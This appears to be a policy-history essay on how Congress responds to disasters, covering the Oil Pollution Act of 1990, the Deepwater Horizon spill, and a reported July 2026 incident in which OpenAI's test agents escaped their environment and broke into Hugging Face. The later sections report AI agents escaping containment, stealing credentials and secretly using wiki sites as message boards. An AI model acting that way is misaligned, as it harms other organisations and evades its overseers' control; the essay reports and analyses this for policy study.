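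The House passed H.R. 1465 on November 9, 1989, by 375 votes to 5, but it had already supported similar legislation by wide margins before the spill. It passed such legislation by 322 to 59 in 1977 and, combined with hazardous-waste provisions, by 288 to 11 in 1980. Support among those voting rose only from about 96 percent in 1980 to about 99 percent in 1989. The obstacle had always been finding a text that both chambers would accept.

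The Senate passed its own version ten days later, according to NOAA's timeline *30 Years Ago*, and the House rejected the changes. Negotiators from seven House committees and three Senate committees had to reconcile the two versions, according to the summary *1990 Oil Spill Bill*. They did not meet until April 25, 1990, more than a year after the accident.

They disagreed mainly about pre-emption and double hulls. A double hull adds a second steel skin, which can keep the oil in if a reef or another ship tears the outer one. In *Oil Slicks*, Ridgeway (1990) accused legislators from Alaska and Louisiana of blocking the double-hull requirement on behalf of the shipping and oil industries. He also reported that Mitchell, by then the Senate majority leader, had promised a Louisiana senator that the Senate would not require double hulls. He attributed this to unnamed insiders, and his account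 of the negotiations is hostile, so his claims about private deals need caution.

Delay was part of the oil industry's plan. *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, in the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, reported that oil lobbyists thought time was on their side because it gave them more chances to win changes. The strategy made sense if public attention fades as Downs described, but it depended on nothing else going wrong, and tankers kept having accidents that gave attention little chance to fade. In February 1990 a tanker ran over its own anchor and spilled more than 400,000 gallons near Huntington Beach, California. An oil barge exploded in New Jersey in March. In June, while the negotiators were still arguing, the *Mega Borg* caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico off Galveston and released millions of gallons. NOAA counts about 8 million gallons from collisions, groundings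 and pipeline leaks along American coasts between the summers of 1989 and 1990, not including another million that Hurricane Hugo released in the US Virgin Islands.

By then the administration and some Senate negotiators supported double hulls, at least for new tankers. The final bill also left states free to pass stricter liability laws and keep their own funds, which was close to what the Senate had wanted in 1986. Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for US* (1990) reported that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that this would allow states to impose unlimited liability. The negotiators left out two international treaties on spill compensation. The administration wanted them, but senators objected because the treaties would have overridden American liability laws.

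In August the Senate approved the final text by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 360 to 0. Bush signed it on August 18, 1990, 512 days after the accident. The drug amendments had taken 87 days from the front-page story about thalidomide. Congress already had proposals in both cases, but the oil bill still needed an agreement on state law, which seven Congresses had failed to reach.

### What the Act requires

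The Act dealt with payment, prevention and emergency response together. Its main provisions were these:

- The owner or operator responsible for a spill must pay for the cleanup and for economic and environmental damage, up to a limit. The limit does not apply if the spiller was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety rule, failed to report the spill or refused reasonable cooperation with the cleanup, according to the National Academies.
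- A trust fund of $1 billion, which the industry pays for mainly through a tax on each barrel of oil, covers costs that the spiller does not.
- Ships carrying oil need plans for preventing and responding to spills, and the Coast Guard must approve them.
- New tankers need double hulls, and older ones with single hulls had to leave service over about 25 years.
- Crews face stricter rules on qualifications, training and testing for drugs and alcohol.

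One section of the Act required companies to keep cleanup equipment in Prince William Sound and train local people to use it. The Act also gave a legal basis to a council of residents that reviews how the oil terminal and its tankers operate. According to Alyeska Pipeline's *1990*, residents had started such a council in 1989 at the suggestion of a group of local fishers, and Alyeska, which runs the terminal, had signed a contract with it before Congress acted. Another clause, obviously aimed at the *Exxon Valdez*, barred any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons in the sound after March 22, 1989, from returning there.

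The trust fund and the liability rules came from the old bills and would have been familiar to Jones's committee in 1976. They determine who pays after a spill and discourage carelessness only indirectly. The provisions on hulls, crews and planning more directly addressed what had gone wrong in Alaska. *Crisis, Policy Learning, and the Emergence of a Regime for Oil Spill Risks* (Eisner, 2014) describes the change as adding prevention to a policy of shifting the cost of spills. So the accident both helped an old proposal through Congress and broadened it beyond the bill Jones had introduced eight days before the ship grounded.

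Some provisions had little to do with the accident. The Act suspended oil and gas exploration off the coast of North Carolina, Jones's home state. In *Statement Signing Oil Pollution Act 1990* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), Bush called this provision unrelated and promised to seek its repeal. He also worried that large shippers would avoid the new liability by leaving the business to small companies that could not pay for a major spill.

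Large oil spills became less frequent after 1990. Eisner reports that spills of more than a million gallons occurred in every year from 1973 to 1990 except 1977, but in only two years between 1991 and 2009. Worldwide, a tanker owners' federation counted 358 spills of seven tons or more in the 1990s and 181 in the following decade. In 2017, the Congressional Research Service thought that the Act's threat of broad liability and the high cost of the *Exxon Valdez* spill had both probably contributed to the fall in the volume spilled. Their effects are hard to separate. Exxon paid more than $1 billion in civil and criminal settlements on top of the cleanup, so other shipowners had reason to prevent spills even without a new law.

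### Would the law have passed without the spill?

Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, disputes the popular belief that the *Exxon Valdez* brought about the law. He studied several decades of policy on coastal spills and concludes that crises can be instrumental, but argues that they combine with other short- and long-term factors, some of which favour dramatic change while others prevent it. He defines a crisis as either a single catastrophe or a series of attention-getting spills in a short time. The period from March 1989 to the summer of 1990 contained both.

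One of Kurtz's long-term factors is where the issue had been decided. He writes that provisions to control spills had languished for decades in a few congressional subcommittees friendly to industry, an arrangement much like Baumgartner and Jones's policy monopoly. Representative Jones's history fits this description only in part. His committee approved a liability bill in every Congress from 1975, and the full House usually passed it, so that proposal hardly languished. The description fits prevention better, because the earlier bills were mainly about compensation, and double hulls became a central question only after the Exxon Valdez spill.

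The political climate was also changing before the accident. Wallenberg describes the 1988 presidential election as the first in which the candidates' environmental records mattered substantially to voters. Bush had promised to be the environmental president and had attacked his opponent over pollution in Boston Harbor. The Congress that passed the oil law also passed the first comprehensive changes to the Clean Air Act in thirteen years, after a presidential proposal and long bargaining over costs. Supporters of an oil-spill law therefore had a president who needed environmental achievements and a Congress that was settling old disputes. Mitchell, who had sponsored the Senate's 1986 bill, now led the Senate.

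These factors were partly connected to the spill. At its first anniversary, Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Learning from Oil Spills off Alaska, California* called the accident the catalyst that had revived environmentalism as a grassroots force. The journal wrote for the oil industry and may have overstated the strength of the industry's opponents, but if it was even partly right, the spill produced some of the favourable climate of 1990.

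A modest liability law could well have passed by the end of 1990 without the *Exxon Valdez*. Jones had already introduced the bill, the Reagan administration had dropped its opposition in 1984, and the deadline for the oil tax gave everyone a reason to finish. But Congress had already let one such deadline pass, and many House members still firmly supported pre-emption in the June 1989 committee vote, even after the accident. A law that required double hulls and left the states free to impose unlimited liability is much harder to imagine, because the industry had opposed both and had long been able to count on the House and Senate failing to agree.

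Alyeska Pipeline goes too far in the other direction when it says that comprehensive legislation on oil spills attracted little interest in Congress until the morning of the accident. By then, the House had passed bills on the subject in five Congresses. The spill and those that followed seem to have made it politically riskier for Congress to fail again. In 1986, legislators could go home without passing a law and few voters would notice. By the summer of 1990, any member who blocked the bill risked having to explain that decision during the next spill.

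### Damage that anyone could see

Congress passed a major law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill but not after Three Mile Island. The difference between the accidents that best fits Birkland's theory is that anyone could see the oil on the beaches and birds, while the reactor's damage was hidden and each side could interpret it as it liked. The accidents were equally sudden, and the public learned of both equally quickly, so those factors don't explain the different outcomes.

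Oil companies had allies in Congress, but even the companies wanted a federal law, provided that it overrode state laws. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the debate was therefore more about the terms of a law than about whether to pass one, and each new spill made the industry's preferred terms harder to defend. By contrast, no second reactor accident in the United States put similar pressure on Congress in the year after Three Mile Island.

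But visibility cannot explain the whole contrast. The NRC could act under its existing powers, while only Congress could decide whether to let Maine hold a shipowner liable without limit. Even if television had shown the melted fuel, much of the response might still have come from the NRC.

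## Deepwater Horizon: high visibility and little new legislation

On April 20, 2010, explosions wrecked the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked until engineers capped it on July 15. About 206 million gallons of oil escaped, almost nineteen times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled, and the oil fouled nearly 1,100 miles of shoreline.

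After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, tightened its rules within six months, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety or liability for spills. If visible damage was what got the Oil Pollution Act through Congress in 1990, a much larger spill with heavier coverage should have led to a comparable law.

### Three months of coverage

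From late May, a live video feed from the seabed let anyone watch the oil pouring out. *PBS NewsHour* put a running estimate of the volume on its website. According to Pew Research Center's *100 Days of Gushing Oil*, the spill filled 22 percent of the news coverage Pew tracked between April 20 and July 28. The economy was next, at 12 percent. From May 24 to June 20 the spill's share was 38 percent, and Adweek reported a peak of 44 percent in the last week of that period.

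Most disasters disappear from the news much faster. The 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, which left 33 people dead, took up 51 percent of coverage in its first week and 7 percent in its second. The Gulf spill stayed in the news because the well kept leaking and each attempt to plug it was a new story. In Pew Research Center surveys during those months, the share of Americans who said they were following the spill "very closely" was often between 50 and 60 percent.

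Attention to drilling policy faded sooner. In *Reform in Real Time*, the political scientist Carrigan counted articles in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* that mentioned offshore oil or gas. The count rose from 20 in March 2010 to more than 200 in May. It fell sharply in June, while the well was still leaking, and was approaching its usual level by August.

Public opinion also shifted toward protecting the environment, then back. In a March 2010 Gallup poll, Americans prioritized energy production over the environment by seven percentage points. A month into the spill, the environment led by 16 points. By March 2011, energy led again by nine points, its largest lead since Gallup began asking the question in 2001.

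### Sixty hearings and three minor laws

Congress paid attention too. Carrigan found only one hearing from 1996 to 2009 with testimony from the offshore regulator that dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mostly about drilling on land. He found 13 in 2010 alone. Across all committees, Congress had held more than 60 hearings on the spill by November, and members had introduced over 150 proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* (2010).

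Three bills with oil-spill provisions had become law by then. One let the Coast Guard draw more money from the oil-spill trust fund for the Gulf response, and another provided $94 million for spill-related programmes. The most substantial was a Coast Guard bill that the House had first passed in October 2009, six months before the explosion. Its oil provisions were mainly about ships. One required tugs to escort certain double-hulled tankers through Prince William Sound in Alaska.

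The House went much further and on July 30 passed the CLEAR Act, which would have removed the limit on an offshore well operator's liability for damage, including damage from the BP spill. The bill would also have set up a programme to restore the Gulf and written a reorganisation of the offshore regulator into law. HuffPost reported that it passed by 209 votes to 193, whereas the House's 1989 oil-spill bill had passed almost unanimously.

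A House committee also approved a bill with detailed requirements for well design and blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. The bill would have addressed the cause of the accident more directly than the liability provisions, but the House had not passed it by November.

### Why the Senate did not vote

Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, had promised the Senate a broad energy bill, and many Democrats wanted it to include a limit on carbon emissions. The Democrats gave up on that plan on July 22, a week after engineers capped the well. Associated Press' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010) quotes John Kerry, the plan's lead sponsor, as saying "we don't have one Republican vote". Reid introduced a narrower bill on July 28 that combined spill liability with incentives for energy efficiency and for electric and natural gas vehicles. He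 shelved it on August 3, three days before the scheduled summer recess.

Reid needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, and two Democrats from oil-producing states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, opposed the liability provision. The 1990 Act made an offshore operator pay all cleanup costs but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million. Opponents of lifting the cap said smaller companies would have to leave the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats shelve oil spill legislation until fall*. Lisa Murkowski, the senior Republican on the energy committee, complained that Reid had put the bill together in secret. Roll Call's *Reid Punting on Oil Spill Bill* (2010) reported that other Republicans asked for more time, and Reid said he hoped to win them over in the autumn.

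Landrieu and Begich began negotiating a compromise on the cap in September, but they had not introduced a bill by the spring of 2011, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. By then, Republicans had won control of the House. Ramseur (2012) observed in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* that proposals to encourage offshore drilling advanced further in the new Congress than proposals about spills. Congress never removed the cap, though the Interior Department raised it to about $134 million in 2014 under a power in the 1990 Act to adjust for inflation.

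The main law Congress passed in response to the spill was the RESTORE Act, enacted in July 2012 as part of a transportation bill. It sends 80 percent of the water-pollution penalties from the spill to the Gulf states and a restoration council, for environmental repair and economic development. The money would otherwise have gone into the national oil-spill fund. The president's commission on the spill had estimated that the penalties could be between $4.5 billion and $21.5 billion. But the Act placed no new requirements on wells, equipment or crews. Senators from the Gulf could support it whatever they thought of drilling, because it brought money to their states and cost the oil industry nothing beyond penalties it already faced.

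### What the Interior Department changed

The department's most visible step was to break up the Minerals Management Service, the agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected royalties. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the split in May 2010, while the well was still leaking. The administration argued that officials who promoted drilling should not also regulate it. By late 2011, separate bureaus handled leasing and safety, and a third office collected royalties.

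Carrigan considers this reform largely symbolic. Before the spill, members of Congress worried more about lost royalties than about safety, and several bills, including the original 2009 version of the CLEAR Act, would have merged oil and gas functions rather than divided them. After the break-up, the leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and a senior official told government auditors that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. The scandal that had discredited the old agency involved a small group in the royalty division, not rig inspectors. Employees in that group had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

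The new drilling rules had more practical effect. At the end of May, the department suspended the drilling of new wells in water more than 500 feet deep. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the suspension as too broad, and the department replaced it with another that had much the same effect. The department lifted the second suspension in October, but companies then had to meet the new requirements, and it did not approve the first deepwater permit until the end of February 2011.

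The same judge struck down a safety notice from June because the department had skipped the public comment procedure. By then the department had issued a formal drilling safety rule, which required more testing of blowout preventers and independent checks of well designs. A second rule, also from October 2010, required companies to have a plan for finding and managing hazards, including human error. The regulator and the American Petroleum Institute had worked on such plans since the early 1990s, and the regulator had begun drafting a rule in 2006. According to Carrigan, it took the spill to make the plans compulsory. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, except that an agency rather than a legislature adopted the ready-made proposal.

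The industry again followed the example nuclear companies had set after Three Mile Island. It created a Center for Offshore Safety modelled on INPO, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the industry.

These reforms have proved easy to revise. In 2016 the safety bureau issued a broader well-control rule with stricter standards for blowout preventers. The first Trump administration loosened parts of it in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. In April 2026 the second Trump administration announced that it would reunite the leasing and safety bureaus, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on July 10 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burgum promised to keep existing protections, that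 an industry association said overlap between the two agencies caused delays, and that an environmental group recalled the old agency being too close to the companies it regulated. Senior Democrats had asked for an investigation two days before Burgum signed (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, undoing it may not change much either. But his evidence comes mostly from the bureaus' first year, and they had another fourteen years to diverge. The rules probably matter more, and the department is also revising them. By early August 2026, it had proposed easing its 2016 rule on exploratory Arctic drilling (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

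### Comparing the explanations

Party division most directly explains why the bill failed in the Senate, where the Democrats needed at least one Republican vote and had none. But opposition also came from Democrats in oil-producing states, such as Landrieu and Begich, so the bill would have been in trouble even in a less partisan Senate. The comparison with 1989 is also imperfect, because most of the House already supported an oil-spill law before that year's spill.

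Kahn's finding that committed environmentalists propose more ambitious bills after a disaster may apply here too. Unlimited liability was an ambitious demand, and raising the limit instead of removing it might have attracted more votes. But Landrieu and Begich failed to produce even that compromise, which suggests that a milder bill would also have struggled.

Work on a climate bill delayed the Senate's response to the spill. Senate leaders were trying to assemble that bill while oil was still flowing and coverage was at its height, and the spill bill did not appear until thirteen days after the leak had stopped. An earlier, separate bill might have done better. The delay can only be part of the explanation, because senators had several more months after the recess and still did not vote.

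The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 probably reduced the pressure on lawmakers. Under it BP already owed the full cost of the cleanup, and exceptions such as the one for gross negligence could have removed the $75 million cap on its liability for other damages. BP also agreed in June 2010 to finance an independent claims facility, which had awarded about $6 billion by February 2012. Ramseur reports that BP estimated its total costs at about $41 billion. People on the Gulf coast complained about the facility, but few could say that the cap had let BP escape payment. A smaller company might not have been able or willing to pay so much, and that gap in the law remained.

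The oil industry also had less reason to bargain than it did before 1990, when it wanted a federal law that would override state laws. The 2010 bills would mainly have raised its costs, so its allies lost nothing by letting them fail.

The department's power to act alone explains why safety rules changed without a statute, as they had after Three Mile Island. It explains Congress's inaction less well, since both the House bill and Reid's would have put the reorganisation into law. It did lower the political risk of failing to legislate, because senators could vote against a bill, or never vote at all, while the government was visibly acting on drilling. The evidence therefore best supports the view that the Senate lacked the votes and that, because of existing law and the department's new rules, few people pressed it to find them. One case cannot show how much each factor contributed.

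The pictures may still have had some effect, since hearings multiplied and a safety rule that had been in preparation for years became compulsory. But *Social and Political Convergence on Environmental Events* (Hoffbauer and Ramos, 2014), which studied statements about the spill from sources including oil companies and the White House, found that political actors converged on the spill according to cycles of timing and not according to how visual or simple it was. The claim that a visible disaster brings a statute fails in this case, even though the spill was about as visible as an industrial accident can be.

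Congress did pass a pipeline safety law in January 2012, which Ramseur attributes mainly to oil pipeline spills. Those spills had received far less coverage than the Gulf spill. But Congress renews the pipeline safety programme every few years, and a bill was already due.

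## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the response in Washington

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a long series of actions on its own. Neither company knew about the attack at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

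The attack caused no physical harm and left almost nothing to photograph, but the public learned of it within days. It therefore shows how American politicians respond to an AI failure that becomes public. By early December they had introduced several bills but had not agreed on a law.

### How the attack became public

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI system had run the whole operation over a weekend and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had informed law enforcement, but it named no attacker and did not know which AI model had powered the attack.

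For the next few days, coverage of the attack on Hugging Face did not identify who was responsible. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

One early political response to the attack was to argue for fewer restrictions on AI. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attacker's records with leading commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Donald Trump's council of science advisers, argued that such restrictions put American models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach* (2026).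 Hugging Face had said it was not arguing against safety measures, but while nobody knew who was responsible, opponents of restrictions could cite the attack in their favour as easily as supporters could.

OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and the public knew by July 23. Attention then turned to the conduct of one famous company. Hugging Face's records had not revealed whose agents these were, whereas the *Exxon Valdez* had carried its owner's name.

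OpenAI was slower to explain what had gone wrong. By July 24 it faced growing calls to publish more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long account with OpenAI's short one. Independent reports did not appear until August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. Because Hugging Face had announced the attack, OpenAI could not decide whether people heard of it, but OpenAI still controlled much of what they could learn about its cause.

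### Bills and promises from July to December

On July 23, one week after Hugging Face's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) calls the attack the trigger for the bill. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents, preserve forensic records and keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The secretary of homeland security could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

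The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes the shutdown power more narrowly, as applying when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. If that is right, the attack that prompted the bill would probably not have been serious enough to permit a shutdown.

The sponsors could move quickly partly because the idea of a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems was familiar. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of likely voters taken a month before the attack, had already raised it.

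Congress moved more slowly. On September 3, Sabin (2026) wrote in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that Washington had been slow to respond to the attack and to other tests in which agents took unauthorised actions. The bill was the Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would give the federal standards agency a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Several technology companies and trade groups supported it. The bill might help a company notice a strange agent on its network, but it would not require developers to contain the agents they test.

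Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, soon opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. By mid-September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that recent hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do.

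On September 15, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord relied largely on measures such as internal and external auditors. Nuclear and oil companies had also promised to police themselves after their accidents, but federal agencies could still close a reactor or refuse a drilling permit. No agency had comparable powers over AI developers.

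Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, circulated its own draft bill in October. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the bill would let the federal government block the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June.

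In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It had more than two dozen members by December 1, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Besides working on bills, the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. It would consult members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what had happened. A caucus cannot compel companies to answer, so the plan depends on what those contacts know and are willing to share.

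In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Legislators had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, the same question that had held up oil-spill legislation for fourteen years. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also disagreed about this. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had not agreed to her changes.

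By December 1, 138 days had passed since Hugging Face's announcement. The drug amendments of 1962 were signed 87 days after the first front-page story, and the oil-spill law 512 days after the accident.

### Other causes of the attention

The attack could easily get credit for the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced about a month earlier, in June 2026. As introduced, the bill would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model's internal use if that use posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A supporter could now cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass these provisions, but the attack did not inspire them.

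In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about their own products. Solender links the burst of cooperation between the parties the following week to their warnings, which he writes revived existing proposals, including the kill-switch bill. But Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking, so the warnings don't fully explain the cooperation. The warnings probably prompted legislators to act that month, using the attack as evidence.

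The data centres that run AI models had made AI a local issue. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect electricity customers from costs connected with data centres. The bill had other purposes, so the vote is only a rough sign of priorities. Still, unlike an attack on one company's servers, data centres affect electricity bills and have neighbours who can organise against them.

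Congress also seemed closer to acting on chip exports than on AI agents. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China led both parties to seek tighter controls. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, although he had warned in September against burdening AI companies with regulation. Supporters of the controls had draft language ready and the defence bill to attach it to, and they could present the issue as competition with China.

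The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on more than half of voters. Crowell & Moring, apparently citing the same poll, reports that 56 percent called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

The exit poll is weak evidence of how voters reacted to the attack, because its question combined AI with data centres. Voters angry about electricity prices would have given the same answer as voters frightened by escaped agents. The result still gives the new majority a reason to legislate, but Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. Democrats also disagree about who should do the work. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against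 a special panel on AI because it would take authority from their own committees.

### What the polls measured

Public opinion about the pace of AI hardly changed after the attack. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) also found 63 percent in a poll of July 25 to 27, just after OpenAI's role became public. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 percent in a September AP-NORC poll. The pollsters used different samples and wording, which could hide a small change in opinion, but a sharp one would probably have shown.

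Many people wanted more regulation well before July. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65 percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Anyone comparing opinion in autumn 2026 with that in 2025 could therefore mistake an existing trend for an effect of the attack, much as early comparisons exaggerated the effect of Three Mile Island.

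Public concern may have grown after July, but the evidence is weak. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39 percent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. The later poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could be chance. It could also reflect the warnings from AI company employees, which came before the poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey from the same week, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

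An October ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll, reported by The Pulse of NH, was closer to the subject of the attack. In it, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. The summer's news may well explain why hacking ranked so high, but a single poll cannot show that opinion changed.

All of these questions measure worry about AI rather than awareness of the attack. The most direct evidence on awareness comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups that tested arguments for AI safety rules on conservative and liberal men and women. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session, and many were horrified when they learned of it. Participants discussed the attack in sessions on August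 13 and 20, about a month after Hugging Face's announcement.

Engagious had held a first round of sessions in late July, with a script that cited warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced these predictions with an account of a real event, the attack, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

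The focus groups were not a representative sample, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the difference may not be entirely due to the attack. The first-round participants had supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The attack seems to have made the danger more believable, but it does not seem to have been necessary for the public to support regulation.

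More people may have heard about the companies' warnings than about the attack. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The comparison is rough, because people often overstate how closely they follow the news and the focus groups met a month before the poll. But if it is even partly right, many Americans heard that AI was dangerous without hearing about the event that best supported the claim.

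### How well the attack fits Birkland's criteria

The attack was sudden, taking place over a weekend. It also nearly meets the requirement that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time. Hugging Face told the public within days of finding the intrusion, and even OpenAI did not know at first what its agents had done. The FDA and Merrell, by contrast, had known about thalidomide for more than seven months before most Americans did. Regulators and AI companies had no time to agree privately on an account of the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI knew more than anyone else once it identified its agents.

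The attack was also rare. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. By September there were reports of other breaches, and Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of "incidents" in the plural. This fits Kingdon's view that a second event makes the first harder to dismiss as a fluke. If such breaches become routine, Birkland's later work suggests that each one will attract less attention.

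The attack meets the harm criterion only as a sign of what might happen next. Hugging Face lost control of some data and credentials and had to rebuild part of its systems. As after Three Mile Island, the two sides could interpret the outcome differently. Supporters of regulation could argue that more capable agents might attack a hospital or a power grid. Opponents could reply that Hugging Face had detected the intruder, with the help of its own AI tools, and removed it within days. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained in late July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

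The harm also fell on groups that were unlikely to campaign. The direct victim was another AI company, which advised its users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. That is a minor chore compared with what happened to the fishers of Prince William Sound or the families of children injured by thalidomide.

There was also very little to show. Hugging Face's main record of the attack was a log of more than 17,000 actions. Platformer illustrated its column with the company's logo, and Axios illustrated Sabin's article on the Stop Rogue AI Act with a drawing of a tiny robot breaking out of a chat box. People drew on images from fiction instead, as many had done with *The China Syndrome* in 1979. Participants in the August focus groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*, though the script had referred to Hollywood.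 A reader who commented on Hugging Face's announcement called the attack the plot of *Terminator 2* without any such prompt. Films can help people imagine an event they can't see, but they also make it easier to dismiss the event as fantasy.

The lack of images and injuries probably helps explain why so few of Engagious' participants had heard of the attack. It explains the lack of a law less convincingly. The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed eleven people and produced three months of pictures, and the Senate still did not vote on its main spill bill. In 2026 several members of Congress responded to the attack even though it fit the theory poorly, but the speaker and the president opposed quick action, and legislators had not agreed on a text.

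## AI incidents that became public weeks or months later

Hugging Face found the July attack itself and announced it within days. Several other AI incidents of 2026 did not become public for weeks or months, and in some, even the company that built the model did not know what the model had done.

Some of these delays occurred because the developer had not noticed the incident, and others because it knew but had not told the public. Better monitoring can shorten the first kind of delay, but the second usually lasts until the developer or someone else discloses the incident. Journalists ended at least two of the delays. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after Reuters had revealed that the agents had taken over a German wiki.

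| What happened, and when | When the developer knew | Who made it public | Delay | Official response before and after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
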